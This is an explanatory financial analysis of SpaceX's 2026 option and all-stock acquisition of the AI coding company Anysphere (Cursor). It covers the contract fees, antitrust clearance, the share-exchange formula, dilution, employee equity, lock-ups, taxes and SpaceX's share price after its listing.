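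Forrester's reservation was different. It was that Cursor didn't supply what executives look for when they want agents for customer support or finance. Programmers who choose a tool for themselves give a supplier "a foot in the door", but those executives want a much broader platform, along with consultants and years of reliable support. By the time Forrester wrote, all 11 of Musk's xAI cofounders had also left, which was unlikely to reassure a company considering a long contract.

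Cursor's corporate customers alone don't explain the $60 billion price, which comes to $1.2 million for each of the 50,000 companies. At early March's rate, they were paying about $1.2 billion a year, or around $24,000 each on average. SpaceX would need them to spend far more, or to bring other benefits, such as better models and sales of other Grok products.

### A story for investors

In *SpaceX x Cursor*, published two days after SpaceX announced the option, Granda (2026) thought that SpaceX wanted Cursor partly for the story it could tell investors before its shares were listed. He valued the rocket and satellite businesses at around $1.5 trillion, while the rumoured value for the listing was $2 trillion. He thought investors would be paying the other $500 billion mainly for an optimistic story about AI, and that each new commitment to AI made that gap harder to justify.

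SpaceX's prospectus claimed a potential market of $28.5 trillion, 93% of it in AI, as Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reported. AI applications for businesses made up $22.7 trillion, or about 80% of the total, and SpaceX had the least to show in that area. Naming Cursor in the prospectus helped fill that gap, and the option to buy Anysphere let SpaceX do so before it had bought the company.

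Granda also called the deal a "clear admission" that SpaceX's AI division was well behind the leading AI companies. He argued that if its own work were competitive, it wouldn't need to pay an outside team to train coding models on its chips. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* similarly described the June agreement as a way to help Grok catch up on code. In its passages on Cursor, SpaceX wrote instead of accelerating and enhancing Grok, though Musk had already conceded in March that Grok was behind in coding.

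Some of Granda's other expectations were less accurate. He thought the timing would let SpaceX leave the details of Cursor out of its prospectus. SpaceX included a section on Cursor, though it gave no revenue figure, only the remark that Cursor had "historically earned some revenue". He also expected SpaceX to buy the company only if their joint training produced a strong coding model. SpaceX signed the agreement on June 16, three weeks before the two companies introduced Grok 4.5, the joint model that Peers describes in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. The public had seen no good results from the training when SpaceX signed, though its managers may have seen some privately.

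The timing of the signing also counts against the idea that SpaceX wanted Cursor only as a story to help sell its shares. When SpaceX signed on June 16, it had already listed the shares and investors had paid for them. It could still have walked away for a fee $50 billion lower than the purchase price.

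## What did the April 2026 option commit each side to?

SpaceX and Anysphere signed two contracts on April 19, 2026. The Call Option Agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Anysphere for $60 billion. Under the Compute Agreement, SpaceX would provide computing capacity and the two companies would work on AI models together. The contracts depended on each other because, if SpaceX chose not to buy, most of what it owed would count as payment for Anysphere's work under the Compute Agreement.

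SpaceX announced the arrangement two days later in a post on X, which was 72 words long by Granda's count. The partnership combined Cursor's product and its reach among programmers with the Colossus supercomputer, which SpaceX said was equivalent to a million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Quartz (2026). Granda pointed out that SpaceX did not say in the post whether the agreement was binding or whether another company could still make an offer. The New York Times, citing two people, first reported that SpaceX had agreed to buy Anysphere for $50 billion, then updated its story to describe an option, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*.

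Later filings answered Granda's questions by showing that the agreement was binding and the option was exclusive. Under the merger agreement signed in June, included in SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), an approach for as little as 10% of Anysphere's shares or assets counts as a rival proposal.

### What each company had to provide

In its prospectus, SpaceX promised Anysphere "certain GPU cluster compute capacity", meaning use of the specialised chips in its data centres. Anysphere contributed the staff time, know-how and programmers' data that SpaceX wanted for Grok. The companies might also build new models together.

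SpaceX did not have to buy Anysphere, but it would owe $10 billion if it ended the option, or if Anysphere ended it because SpaceX had seriously broken its terms. That sum combined a $1.5 billion termination fee under the option with an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee" under the Compute Agreement. The services fee was pay for Anysphere's work, and SpaceX could avoid it by buying the company.

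These terms pushed SpaceX towards a purchase, because declining would have cost it $10 billion. If it had decided by the autumn that Anysphere was worth only $55 billion, it would still have done better to buy and overpay by $5 billion. Treating shares as cash, it should have declined only if it valued Anysphere at less than $50 billion. Even allowing for that simplification, SpaceX had already given up much of its freedom to decline two months before it signed the merger agreement.

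The option committed Anysphere to sell for $60 billion if SpaceX chose to buy, even if the company had become worth more. The Next Web reported that the option ran to the end of 2026. Until then, Anysphere could not sell to a higher bidder.

### Why Anysphere accepted

Truell wrote on X that he was "excited to partner with the SpaceX team to scale up Composer", Anysphere's own model. He had made training such models a priority in January, and it requires many chips.

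Anysphere was not obviously short of money, but its $2.7 billion in cash would have bought limited compute at the prices AI companies pay. Anthropic paid SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity that included about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, or roughly $3,850 a month per GPU. At that rate, Anysphere's entire cash balance would have paid for about 58,000 GPUs for a year, leaving nothing for salaries or for its bills from Anthropic and OpenAI. The $2 billion funding round it was discussing in April would have added about 43,000 more. This is only a rough guide, because prices vary with the type of chip and the length of the contract, but it suggests why a supplier with spare chips could offer Anysphere something that another group of investors could not.

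The shortage seems to have ended with the sale. When the purchase closed in August, Cursor said it had the largest fleet of GPUs in the world, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. The claim referred to SpaceX's data centres, parts of which SpaceX was also renting out.

The financial terms were better than those of the funding round, too. Anysphere signed with SpaceX two days after Bloomberg reported the talks with investors, and the round went no further. SpaceX offered around 15% more than the roughly $52 billion valuation investors had been ready to accept. If SpaceX decided not to buy, Anysphere, whose gross margin had only just risen above zero, would receive $10 billion. That was five times what the round would have raised, and Anysphere would not have to issue any shares for it.

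The arrangement also had risks for Anysphere. It would spend months helping to improve Grok, a competitor to Composer, and would come to rely on SpaceX's chips. If SpaceX then decided not to buy it, Anysphere would have plenty of money but would need another source of compute, and other buyers might wonder what had put SpaceX off. These risks were probably worth taking at the price. They also explain why Anysphere would want a payment as large as $10 billion, when break-up fees are more often a few per cent of the purchase price.

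### Why SpaceX waited until after its listing

SpaceX took the option while preparing to sell shares to the public. That week, it began three days of meetings with Wall Street analysts to defend a $1.75 trillion valuation, according to Reuters' *This week at SpaceX* (2026). The merger agreement points to two practical reasons for delaying the purchase.

Buying Anysphere before SpaceX went public could have delayed the listing. US securities rules can require a company that is going public to publish audited accounts for a large business it has bought or is about to buy. Anysphere was a four-year-old startup, and even the April 30 balance sheet it provided for the merger agreement was unaudited. Under that agreement, SpaceX could cancel the purchase if it was still private and Anysphere failed to deliver the necessary accounts on time.

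The other reason was the value of SpaceX's shares, which the sellers would receive instead of cash. If SpaceX signed the merger agreement while it was private, the companies would price the shares using its latest quarterly valuation, an estimate that private companies prepare for tax purposes. If SpaceX had listed by then, they would use an average of its closing prices. Anysphere's shareholders had good reason to prefer a price set by outside buyers, and shares they could eventually sell on an exchange.

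In May, people familiar with the plan expected SpaceX to buy Anysphere in July, 30 days after SpaceX's shares began trading, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026). But SpaceX had already exercised the option when it signed the merger agreement on June 16, and it announced the exercise that day, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), Anysphere's law firm.

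The companies could sign so quickly because they had settled much of the agreement in April. Anysphere had given SpaceX access to its documents before granting the option, and both companies' lists of exceptions to their promises had the same date as the option. SpaceX still described its due diligence as "preliminary" in early June, so it had committed to paying at least $10 billion before it finished examining the company.

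### The conditions for completing the purchase

Once SpaceX exercised the option, it had to buy Anysphere if certain conditions were met. Under the first deadline, Anysphere had 48 hours to deliver written consent from shareholders holding a majority of the votes, or SpaceX could cancel.

Anysphere had taken steps in April to make shareholder approval easier to get. It had promised to do its best to get important shareholders to sign agreements supporting a sale. It had also sought separate majorities, one among the founders and other key holders who worked there and one among its investors, to trigger a "drag-along" clause, which lets a majority compel the remaining shareholders to go along with a sale. SpaceX's shareholders did not have to vote.

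The purchase also needed antitrust clearance. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the US government and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials consider whether it would harm competition. The agreement required clearance in certain other jurisdictions too, but SpaceX omitted the schedule listing them from its public filing. The merger could not close if a court order or law forbade it.

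SpaceX could refuse to complete the purchase if Anysphere suffered a "material adverse effect", meaning a serious deterioration in its business, finances or results. The period covered began on April 19, the date of the option, so SpaceX could object to problems that arose before it signed the merger agreement. But the companies excluded many causes. A recession that cut spending on all software wouldn't count unless it hurt Anysphere much more than its competitors. Missing a sales forecast wouldn't count by itself, although the reason for missing it might. The companies also excluded harm that the deal itself did to Anysphere's relations with customers, employees and suppliers, including its AI model providers.

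Anysphere could likewise refuse if SpaceX's business seriously deteriorated. A fall in SpaceX's share price alone was not enough. This exclusion was important because SpaceX had been on the stock market for only a few days.

The companies had 270 days to complete the purchase, until March 13, 2027. If only antitrust clearance was missing by then, either company could extend the deadline by up to 90 days, to June 11. After that, only SpaceX could add another 90 days, to September 9, 2027. Anysphere could therefore have spent almost 15 months waiting for regulators, unable to sell itself to anyone else.

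### Who would have paid if the deal had failed?

Press reports simplified the fees. Bloomberg's sources expected SpaceX to pay a $10 billion break-up fee in cash if the deal didn't go through, while Fortune (2026) mentioned a $1.5 billion termination fee. Both figures were correct, because the $1.5 billion was part of the $10 billion. The merger agreement also included a smaller fee, and in some circumstances the deal could fail without SpaceX paying anything.

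Section 11.04 of the agreement sets out two possible payments from SpaceX to Anysphere. Anysphere could claim the $10 billion "Total Fee" by ending the agreement after SpaceX broke its promises and failed to remedy the breach, or after SpaceX refused to close once every condition had been met. SpaceX would owe the $4 billion "Regulatory Total Fee" if antitrust law permanently blocked the merger, or if the final deadline passed without clearance, as long as the other conditions were met.

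| Why the deal ended after June 16 | Who could end it | What SpaceX would owe |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX broke the agreement or refused to close | Anysphere | $10 billion |
| Antitrust law blocked the merger, or clearance did not come in time | Either company | $4 billion |
| Anysphere broke the agreement and did not put it right | SpaceX | No fee |
| Anysphere's shareholders did not approve within 48 hours | SpaceX | No fee |
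| Both companies agreed to end it | Both together | No fee |

SpaceX could never owe both fees. It could avoid paying the $10 billion if Anysphere had broken the Compute Agreement badly enough to let SpaceX cancel it. This gave Anysphere a strong reason to keep working on the joint models while it waited for the purchase to close.

The split between the two contracts still applied. Only 15% of either payment counted as a termination fee, so "break-up fee" accurately describes only a small part of the money. The other 85% was deferred pay for Anysphere's services. The $10 billion payment would have included a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred pay, as in April. The $4 billion payment would have included $600 million and $3.4 billion, respectively.

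SpaceX had 15 business days to pay after the agreement ended. If it had still been private, it could have chosen between cash and shares, but it had listed its shares before signing, so it would have had to pay in cash. It could have afforded the larger fee, which was a little over 13% of the roughly $74.4 billion it expected to raise from its listing after costs.

The penalty for paying late was weak. If Anysphere sued for the money and won, SpaceX would also owe interest and legal costs, but only up to a combined $10 million. At 7% interest, a $10 billion debt accrues that much in just over five days.

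Anysphere would not have owed SpaceX a fee in any of these cases, though either company could have faced a claim for damages if it committed fraud or a serious, deliberate breach of the agreement. Once SpaceX had paid a fee, Anysphere could not sue it for anything more over the failed merger. The agreement also has a section on specific performance, a court order that makes a party carry out a contract, so Anysphere might have tried to force SpaceX to complete the purchase instead of accepting $10 billion. In that respect SpaceX was more tightly bound after June 16 than under the option, which it could have declined for any reason as long as it paid.

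### How clearance came

SpaceX carried most of the antitrust risk. Besides the $4 billion fee, it had to pay all the filing fees, and it could not withdraw over the cost of satisfying regulators. If regulators had required the companies to sell part of a business, for example, the damage would not have counted as a material adverse effect. In return, SpaceX could direct the companies' strategy for dealing with regulators, after consulting Anysphere.

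The companies had 20 business days to notify the US government, which gave them until about mid-July. If they filed shortly before that deadline, the usual 30-day wait would have brought clearance in roughly the second week of August, which fits what happened. On August 13 the trade publication SatNews reported in *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026) that the formalities were complete, and SpaceX completed the purchase the next day.

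The agreement required the companies to close within four business days of meeting the last condition, unless they agreed on another day. They closed on Friday, August 14, so they probably met that condition on or after Monday, August 10.

The purchase closed 59 days after signing. US officials with serious concerns about a merger can make a "second request" for documents and data, but that usually adds months, so one is very unlikely here. Any doubts among regulators or politicians did not delay the closing past the third quarter, when SpaceX had said it expected to close.

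A quick review is not surprising if officials looked mainly at how much the two companies competed. The purchase removed very little existing competition between them, because SpaceX's AI division had launched its first coding agent only in May and Anthropic and OpenAI both had much larger coding businesses. A harder question for regulators was whether SpaceX might later favour Grok over other companies' models in Cursor.

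## How was $60 billion turned into SpaceX shares?

The merger agreement fixed Anysphere's price in dollars but left open the number of SpaceX shares Anysphere's owners would receive until the last trading day before closing. SpaceX committed about 465 million shares, including those that employees might receive later. This was over 50% more than it would have needed at its share price on the day of signing.

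### A merger through X67 Inc.

SpaceX acquired Anysphere through a merger with X67 Inc., a subsidiary it had set up for the deal, rather than buying shares from their owners one by one. At closing, X67 merged into Anysphere and ceased to exist. X67's shares, all owned by SpaceX, became 1,000 new Anysphere shares, and every old Anysphere share became a right to receive SpaceX shares.

Lawyers call this a reverse triangular merger. Its main advantage is that the purchased company remains the same legal entity, so its customer contracts, leases and licences usually stay in force without a transfer. The merger also binds all shareholders once a majority approves it. An Anysphere shareholder who objected couldn't remain an owner, but could ask a Delaware court to determine the fair value of the shares and demand that amount in cash.

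The agreement in SpaceX's June filing required Anysphere's directors to resign at closing. X67's directors and officers would take over the same posts at Anysphere. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, was X67's president in June and signed the agreement for both SpaceX and X67.

A financial institution acting as exchange agent would distribute the SpaceX shares once holders had returned their forms. Holders would receive only whole shares. The agent would pool the leftover fractions, sell them on the stock market and divide the proceeds, so even this small amount of cash would come from other investors rather than SpaceX.

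### The formula

The agreement turned $60 billion into shares in two steps:

- Value per Anysphere share = $60 billion ÷ Anysphere's fully diluted share count
- Exchange ratio = value per Anysphere share ÷ SpaceX's average share price

According to the agreement, Anysphere had 20.8 million ordinary shares and 19.4 million preferred shares, which investors had bought in its funding rounds, on April 18, the day before the companies signed the option. Employees also held options on 5.1 million shares and up to 1.8 million restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to people who stay long enough or meet certain targets. Together these make an estimated 47.1 million shares, worth about $1,275 each at the sale price.

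Preferred and ordinary shares were worth the same in the merger. Investors in the November 2025 round had paid about $621 a share, based on the $2.3 billion raised and the 3.7 million shares in that series, so they roughly doubled their money in nine months. Investors in the 2024 round had paid about $12 a share by the same calculation, so they made more than 100 times their money.

The agreement counted each option as a whole share when setting the price per share, which slightly favoured SpaceX. If a company with 90 shares and 10 options sells for $10,000, this method values each share at $100. But if employees must pay $20 per share to use their options, each option is worth only $80, and the buyer pays $9,800 in total. Some deals add the $200 that employees would pay to the purchase price, which raises the value of each share to $102. SpaceX's agreement expressly ruled that out.

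The companies valued each SpaceX share at its volume-weighted average closing price over the seven trading days before the deal closed. Suppose SpaceX closed at $100 on a day when investors traded 30 million shares, and at $130 on a day when they traded 10 million. The simple average is $115, but the weighted average is $107.50, because the busier day counts three times as much. Using seven days also reduces the effect of any one unusual day on the price.

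The formula had no cap or floor, so SpaceX would have had to issue however many shares it took to reach $60 billion. The agreement provided for adjustments if either company split its shares, but only to keep the value the same.

### How many shares SpaceX committed

Nordqvist (2026) reported the final numbers from SpaceX's closing filing in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. The values below use the share price these numbers imply.

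| What people held in Anysphere | SpaceX shares | Approximate value | When they receive the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and preferred shares | 389,289,254 | $50.3 billion | At closing |
| Vested stock units | 1,752,426 | $0.2 billion | At closing, less tax |
| Unvested stock units | about 29.1 million | $3.8 billion | As the units vest |
| Options | about 44.4 million | $5.7 billion, before the cost of exercising them | When holders exercise them |
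| Total | about 464.5 million | $60 billion | |

Dividing $60 billion by 464.5 million gives a price of about $129 per SpaceX share. This figure is calculated because Nordqvist's report gives the share counts and the method but not the average price SpaceX used. Based on the April count, each Anysphere share was worth about 9.87 SpaceX shares, though the true ratio was probably slightly lower. At 9.87, the stock units that existed in April would have become at most 17.6 million SpaceX shares. By closing the figure was almost 31 million, so Anysphere had evidently granted more units in the meantime. Because the total stayed at $60 billion, the additional units slightly reduced what everyone else who held Anysphere shares received.

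Market prices from early August offer a partial check on the $129 average, which covers the seven trading days from August 5 to August 13. *SpaceX shares rise even as company insiders get a chance to* (Condon, 2026) reports that SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 14% on August 5 and stood at $110.92 at noon on August 6. That puts the August 5 close at about $108. For the whole period to average $129, the other five days would have had to average around $137, or more if trading was especially heavy on the first two days.

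Such a volatile share could rise that steeply, but the steep rise is a reason to treat $129 as an estimate. The true average would be lower if the closing counts left anything out. Anysphere had about 2.6 million restricted shares in April, which it could take back from employees who left. They were already outstanding, so the 389 million should include them. If that figure leaves them out, the implied price drops to about $122.

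### Who bore the risk of a falling share price?

SpaceX's existing shareholders bore nearly all of this risk until closing. The sellers were due $60 billion worth of shares regardless of the share price, so SpaceX would have to issue more shares if the price fell.

Tech Jack Solutions' *SpaceX's Cursor Merger Filing* (2026) gives a SpaceX share price of $201.80 on June 16, the day of signing. At that price, about 297 million shares would have covered the $60 billion, including employees' awards. SpaceX needed about 167 million more because its shares were worth much less by August.

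The companies could instead have fixed the exchange ratio in June, as SpaceX had done when it bought xAI in February. With a ratio based on $201.80, Anysphere's owners would have received 297 million shares whatever the price in August, and at $129 these would have been worth about $38 billion. The formula protected them from a loss of more than $21 billion. They also gave up any gain, since they would still have received $60 billion worth of shares if SpaceX's share price had doubled over the summer.

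The sellers were less protected against a fall in the last seven days, because a sudden drop would only partly lower the average. If SpaceX's shares had closed at $130 for six days and then at $112 on the seventh, with equal trading each day, the average would have been about $127. The sellers would have received shares priced at $127 but trading at $112, so their $60 billion in shares would have been worth less than $53 billion. A late rise would have had the opposite effect.

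The number of shares has been fixed since closing, so Anysphere's former owners now share the risk of price changes with SpaceX's other shareholders. Every $10 change in the share price changes the value of the 391 million shares they were due at closing by about $3.9 billion.

### How much did this dilute other shareholders?

Issuing new shares dilutes existing shareholders, meaning that each owns a smaller part of the company. Nordqvist calculated that the 391 million shares due at closing were about 3% of the 13.18 billion that SpaceX had on July 28. Someone who owned 1% of SpaceX before the merger owned about 0.97% afterwards. Including all the unvested units and options brings the new shares to about 3.5% of the old total.

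SpaceX's later share count is consistent with this. The company had 13.58 billion shares on October 15, according to its third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). That is about 400 million more than in late July, and the Anysphere merger explains nearly all of the increase.

The day after the companies signed, Stan (2026) pointed out in *SpaceX's soaring stock makes acquisitions cheaper* that SpaceX's shares had risen 50% since the listing, so the deal would cause less dilution. The reasoning was sound but depended on the June price lasting until August. At that price, $201.80, SpaceX would have issued about 250 million shares at closing, or 1.9% of its total, instead of 391 million.

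Dilution left existing shareholders with a smaller part of SpaceX, but SpaceX now owned Anysphere. If Anysphere was worth what SpaceX paid, the existing shareholders' stakes were worth as much as before. Morningstar's *SpaceX* called the dilution "sizable" but the deal "more or less value-neutral", and lowered its estimate of a SpaceX share's value from $63 to $62. It expected more revenue from business customers to offset most of the dilution.

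### What happened to employees' shares and options?

Employees who owned ordinary Anysphere shares outright received SpaceX shares on the same terms as investors. SpaceX replaced employees' options and unvested units with its own, adjusted by the exchange ratio.

Suppose an engineer had 1,000 options to buy Anysphere shares at $50 each. At the estimated ratio of 9.87, these became options to buy 9,870 SpaceX shares. SpaceX divided the $50 by the same ratio and rounded up to the next cent, so each new share would cost the engineer $5.07. At a SpaceX share price of $129, both the original and the new options were worth about $1.22 million after subtracting the cost of exercising them.

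The new awards kept their old vesting dates. They also kept any existing terms that allowed faster vesting if an employee lost their job after a sale of the company. SpaceX promised certain protections to people it dismissed, but it left the details out of the public filing, along with the rules for awards that depended on performance targets.

Unvested units give employees a strong reason to stay, because anyone who leaves before their units vest normally loses them. These units were worth about $3.8 billion at closing, an average of about $3.8 million for each of Anysphere's roughly 1,000 employees, though the actual amounts probably varied enormously. SpaceX doesn't have to issue shares for forfeited units, so it may eventually pay less than $60 billion.

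Units do little to retain people whose shares have already vested. This was a particular problem with Anysphere's founders and early employees, who could own enough SpaceX shares to make further pay unimportant. SpaceX dealt with it through "revest agreements", which some of Anysphere's staff shareholders signed before June 16. Shareholders who sign one agree to re-earn some of the shares they already own by staying at the company. For example, a founder with 100 vested shares might agree that the company can take back 40 of them if the founder leaves within two years, with the number shrinking each month.

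Those figures are invented, because SpaceX left the standard form of the agreement out of its filing. The filing doesn't show who signed, how many shares were at risk or for how long. But SpaceX clearly considered the agreements important, because Anysphere had to deliver signed copies from a specified group of employees by the time the merger closed.

### When could the new owners sell?

A lock-up is a period after a listing or merger in which certain holders may not sell their shares. The merger agreement came with a standard lock-up form, but SpaceX left its text out of the filing too. The agreement required Anysphere itself to sign the form if it received a break-up fee in SpaceX shares. That requirement doesn't show that Anysphere's shareholders had to sign the same form in August, and the filing gives no length for any lock-up on them.

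US securities law restricted resale in any case. SpaceX planned to issue the merger shares as a private placement, meaning without registering them for sale to the public. People who receive unregistered shares in a listed company usually have to wait six months before selling them on the stock market, unless the company registers the shares for resale sooner. For shares issued on August 14, the six months end in mid-February 2027.

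Any such delay matters to other shareholders because Anysphere's former owners received so many SpaceX shares. Condon reported that the number of SpaceX shares free to trade doubled on August 6, when an earlier lock-up on SpaceX insiders ended and released more than 900 million shares. That implies about 1.8 billion tradable shares in early August. If Anysphere's former owners had been able to sell at once, their 391 million shares would have increased that number by more than a fifth.

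The agreement required SpaceX to register the shares behind employees' unvested units and options as soon as practicable after closing. An employee whose units vested in the autumn might therefore have been able to sell those shares before an investor could sell shares received in August, if no lock-up or company trading rule prevented it.

### Why the sellers wanted a tax-free exchange

The companies intended the merger to count as a "reorganization" under section 368(a) of the US tax code. Shareholders who exchange their shares in such a merger generally owe no tax until they sell the new shares.

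An investor who paid $621 for an Anysphere share in November 2025 received 9.87 SpaceX shares worth about $1,275, a gain of $654. If SpaceX had paid cash, the investor would have owed tax on that gain for 2026. In a reorganization, the original $621 becomes the cost of the SpaceX shares for tax purposes, or about $63 a share. If the investor later sells at $129, the taxable gain is about $66 a share.

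Delaying the tax was worth far more to the founders, who had paid almost nothing for their shares. If the tax had been due immediately, a founder with an estimated $2.7 billion stake would have owed about $540 million at the top federal rate of 20% on long-term gains, before any state tax. Founders might have had to pay that before they were allowed to sell their shares.

This tax treatment depends on paying mostly in the buyer's shares, so an all-stock deal fits it well. The agreement describes formal opinions from both sides' law firms, Kirkland & Ellis for Anysphere and Gibson Dunn for SpaceX, that the merger qualified, though such opinions don't bind the tax authorities. The exemption doesn't cover pay, so employees owed income tax on their vested stock units, and SpaceX could hold back part of the 1.75 million shares to cover it.

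## What happened to SpaceX's share price, and who bore the change?

Anysphere's owners received SpaceX shares priced at about $129 each. SpaceX had sold shares to the public at $135 two months earlier, and in between the price rose above $200 and fell to about $108. The merger formula fixed the dollar value of the sellers' payment, so SpaceX's other shareholders bore almost all of that fall.

### From $135 to $211 and back

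On June 11, SpaceX set the terms of its initial public offering at 555.6 million shares for $135 each, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). That comes to $75 billion. The underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, then used their right to buy another 83.3 million shares at the same price. This brought the total raised to about $85.7 billion, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

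| Date in 2026 | Event | Share price | Compared with $135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | First day of trading | $160.95 | +19% |
| June 15 | Second day | about $193 | +43% |
| June 16 | Cursor announcement | $201.80 | +49% |
| Mid-June | Peak | about $211 | +56% |
| August 5 | Day after second-quarter results | about $108 | −20% |
| August 5–13 | Average used for the merger | about $129 | −4% |
| October 20 | Third-quarter results | about $146 | +8% |
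| November 27 | Day after Thanksgiving | $127.44 | −6% |
| December 4 | Latest close | about $132 | −2% |

Several of these prices are calculated from other reported figures. The June 15 price comes from Parameter's report that the shares were up 5.64% at $203.40 the next morning. The October price comes from Musk's plan to give a SpaceX share to every child in the United States. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, valued the gift at $10.5 billion for about 72 million children, or $146 a share. EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) reported that the shares were up 1.51% at $134 before the market opened on December 7, so they had closed at about $132 on the previous trading day.

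*What happened in SpaceX's first earnings report as a public company* (Nusca, 2026) puts the share price's peak at $211, while Google's price data show a high of $225.64. The lower figure may be the highest closing price, and the higher one the highest price reached during trading.

### How a small float magnifies price moves

SpaceX had about 13.2 billion shares after the offering, but nearly all the earlier owners had agreed not to sell for a time. That left 639 million shares, or about 5% of the company, that holders were free to trade (the float).

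Suppose investors want another $8.6 billion worth of SpaceX shares at $135, or about 64 million shares. If every shareholder could sell, the investors would have to persuade the owners of one share in 200 to do so. With only the float available, they need one share in ten, and will probably have to offer a much higher price to get it. Sales by the owners of the other 95% would bring that price down, but those owners can't sell.

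A fairly small group of traders therefore set the price for the whole company. When the shares rose from $135 to $211, SpaceX's market value increased by about $1 trillion, although investors had paid only about $86 billion for the float. Autobound pointed out in August that prices can fall just as abruptly when those traders change their minds, and that the market already knew more shares were coming.

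SpaceX released the locked shares in stages. The schedule below comes from SpaceX's June prospectus, with dates counted from June 11. The numbers are upper limits.

| Date | Shares that holders could begin to sell |
|---|---|
| August 6, 2026 | 912 million |
| August 20 to September 10 | 697 million |
| September 24 to October 24 | 985 million |
| October 22 | 1.3 billion |
| December 8 | 798 million |
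| Early 2027 to about August 2027 | 1.76 billion, held by investors with longer lock-ups |
| June 12, 2027 | 6.4 billion, held by Musk |

The August 6 release raised the float from 639 million shares to as many as 1.55 billion. SpaceX had agreed to release another 456 million shares that day if the price closed at $175.50 or more on at least five of the ten trading days up to its first results. The price was far below that by then, so those shares stayed locked until December.

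Rallies had warned in June that about 2 billion more shares could be sold within 90 days. That total appears to include the 456 million. Excluding those, about 1.55 billion shares remained, still more than twice the original float.

By late October holders could trade up to 4.5 billion shares, about a third of the company. The standard 180-day lock-up was due to end for the last shares after the market closed on December 8, according to *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026).

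### Why did the shares fall?

Condon (2026) wrote in *SpaceX races toward Musk's $1 trillion dream* that investors were preparing for insiders to sell. But the first share release did not cause the drop many had feared. On August 7, the day after it, the stock was up about 18% over five sessions and near the offer price again, according to International Business Times' *SpaceX Stock Surges After Share Unlock Puts Investors to the Test* (2026). Traders may have sold before the release and bought back afterward. Autobound suggested a simpler reason, that insiders had little wish to sell after the stock had fallen around 40%.

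The lock-ups explain the share price in autumn even less well. The price barely moved in the week after SpaceX released 1.3 billion shares on October 22. It then fell 12% in the 30 days to November 27, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026), although no more shares were released in that time.

Better evidence suggests that spending on AI worried investors. On August 4 SpaceX reported second-quarter revenue of $7.8 billion, against forecasts of about $6.9 billion, and a smaller loss than analysts expected. But its shares fell more than 7% in after-hours trading and nearly 14% the next day. SpaceX had spent $18.4 billion on data centres, equipment and other long-term assets in the quarter, six times as much as a year earlier. At that rate it would spend $73.5 billion in a year, while analysts had expected $48.7 billion, according to Fortune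 (2026). Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, said to expect similar spending in the next two quarters.

Musk defended the spending by saying that SpaceX would now reach $1 trillion in annual revenue in 2030, a year sooner than planned. Analysts were less alarmed than shareholders. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) found that analysts sharply raised their forecasts of both earnings and spending after the results.

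But most of the fall came before the results. The shares had risen 9% on August 4 before SpaceX published the results, so they must have closed at about $115 on August 3, already 45% below $211. Fortune attributed part of the earlier decline to general worry about AI spending, which had pulled down other technology companies' shares too. Condon also mentioned fears that Musk had oversold the prospects for space travel and Grok.

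The high starting price probably mattered most. At $211 a share, investors valued SpaceX at about $2.8 trillion, nearly 150 times its 2025 revenue. A price that high depends on profits many years away, so a modest loss of confidence in those profits can cut it sharply. Morningstar's estimate of a share's value after the Cursor deal was $62, well below even the August low.

### The AI division's second and third quarters

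The spending that worried investors in August was mostly for AI, and revenue from it arrived quickly.

| SpaceX's AI division | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| Operating result | loss of $1.26 billion | probably a profit (see below) |
| Capital spending | $15.83 billion | $16.44 billion |

The second-quarter figures are in Nordqvist's report on the closing. The third-quarter capital spending figure comes from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

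SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, its first since listing, and Gerut reported that $2.37 billion of it came from the satellite internet business. That leaves $0.42 billion for AI and rockets together. The rocket business had lost $542 million in the second quarter, partly because it spent over $1 billion developing Starship and other projects. The AI division made about $960 million if the rocket business lost the same amount in the third quarter, or $420 million if it broke even. The AI division would have lost money only if the rocket business earned more than $420 million on revenue of $1.77 billion, which seems unlikely.

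The division can report an operating profit while spending more cash than it brings in. When SpaceX buys a $30,000 chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, so only a small part reduces profit in the first quarter of use. This is called depreciation, and it is one reason the division's second quarter looked so different when measured by adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out depreciation, interest, tax and some other costs. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the division made $1.15 billion by that measure. In the third quarter, it still spent more than twice its revenue on new assets.

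Much of the new revenue came from renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's contract was worth $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate, about half of the division's third-quarter revenue. Cursor belonged to the division for only the last seven weeks of that quarter.

The analyst Craig Moffett argued that SpaceX would need customers outside the technology industry to justify building so much. The concern is reasonable because the largest tenants are AI companies that themselves depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI. Gerut cited forecasts that SpaceX's capital spending would rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028, and its debt from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

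The third-quarter results beat forecasts by a wide margin, but the share price was almost the same a week later and lower by the end of November. Revenue growth had removed one of the August objections, but it was still unclear how much SpaceX would have to spend and borrow to keep growing.

### Did the Cursor deal move the price?

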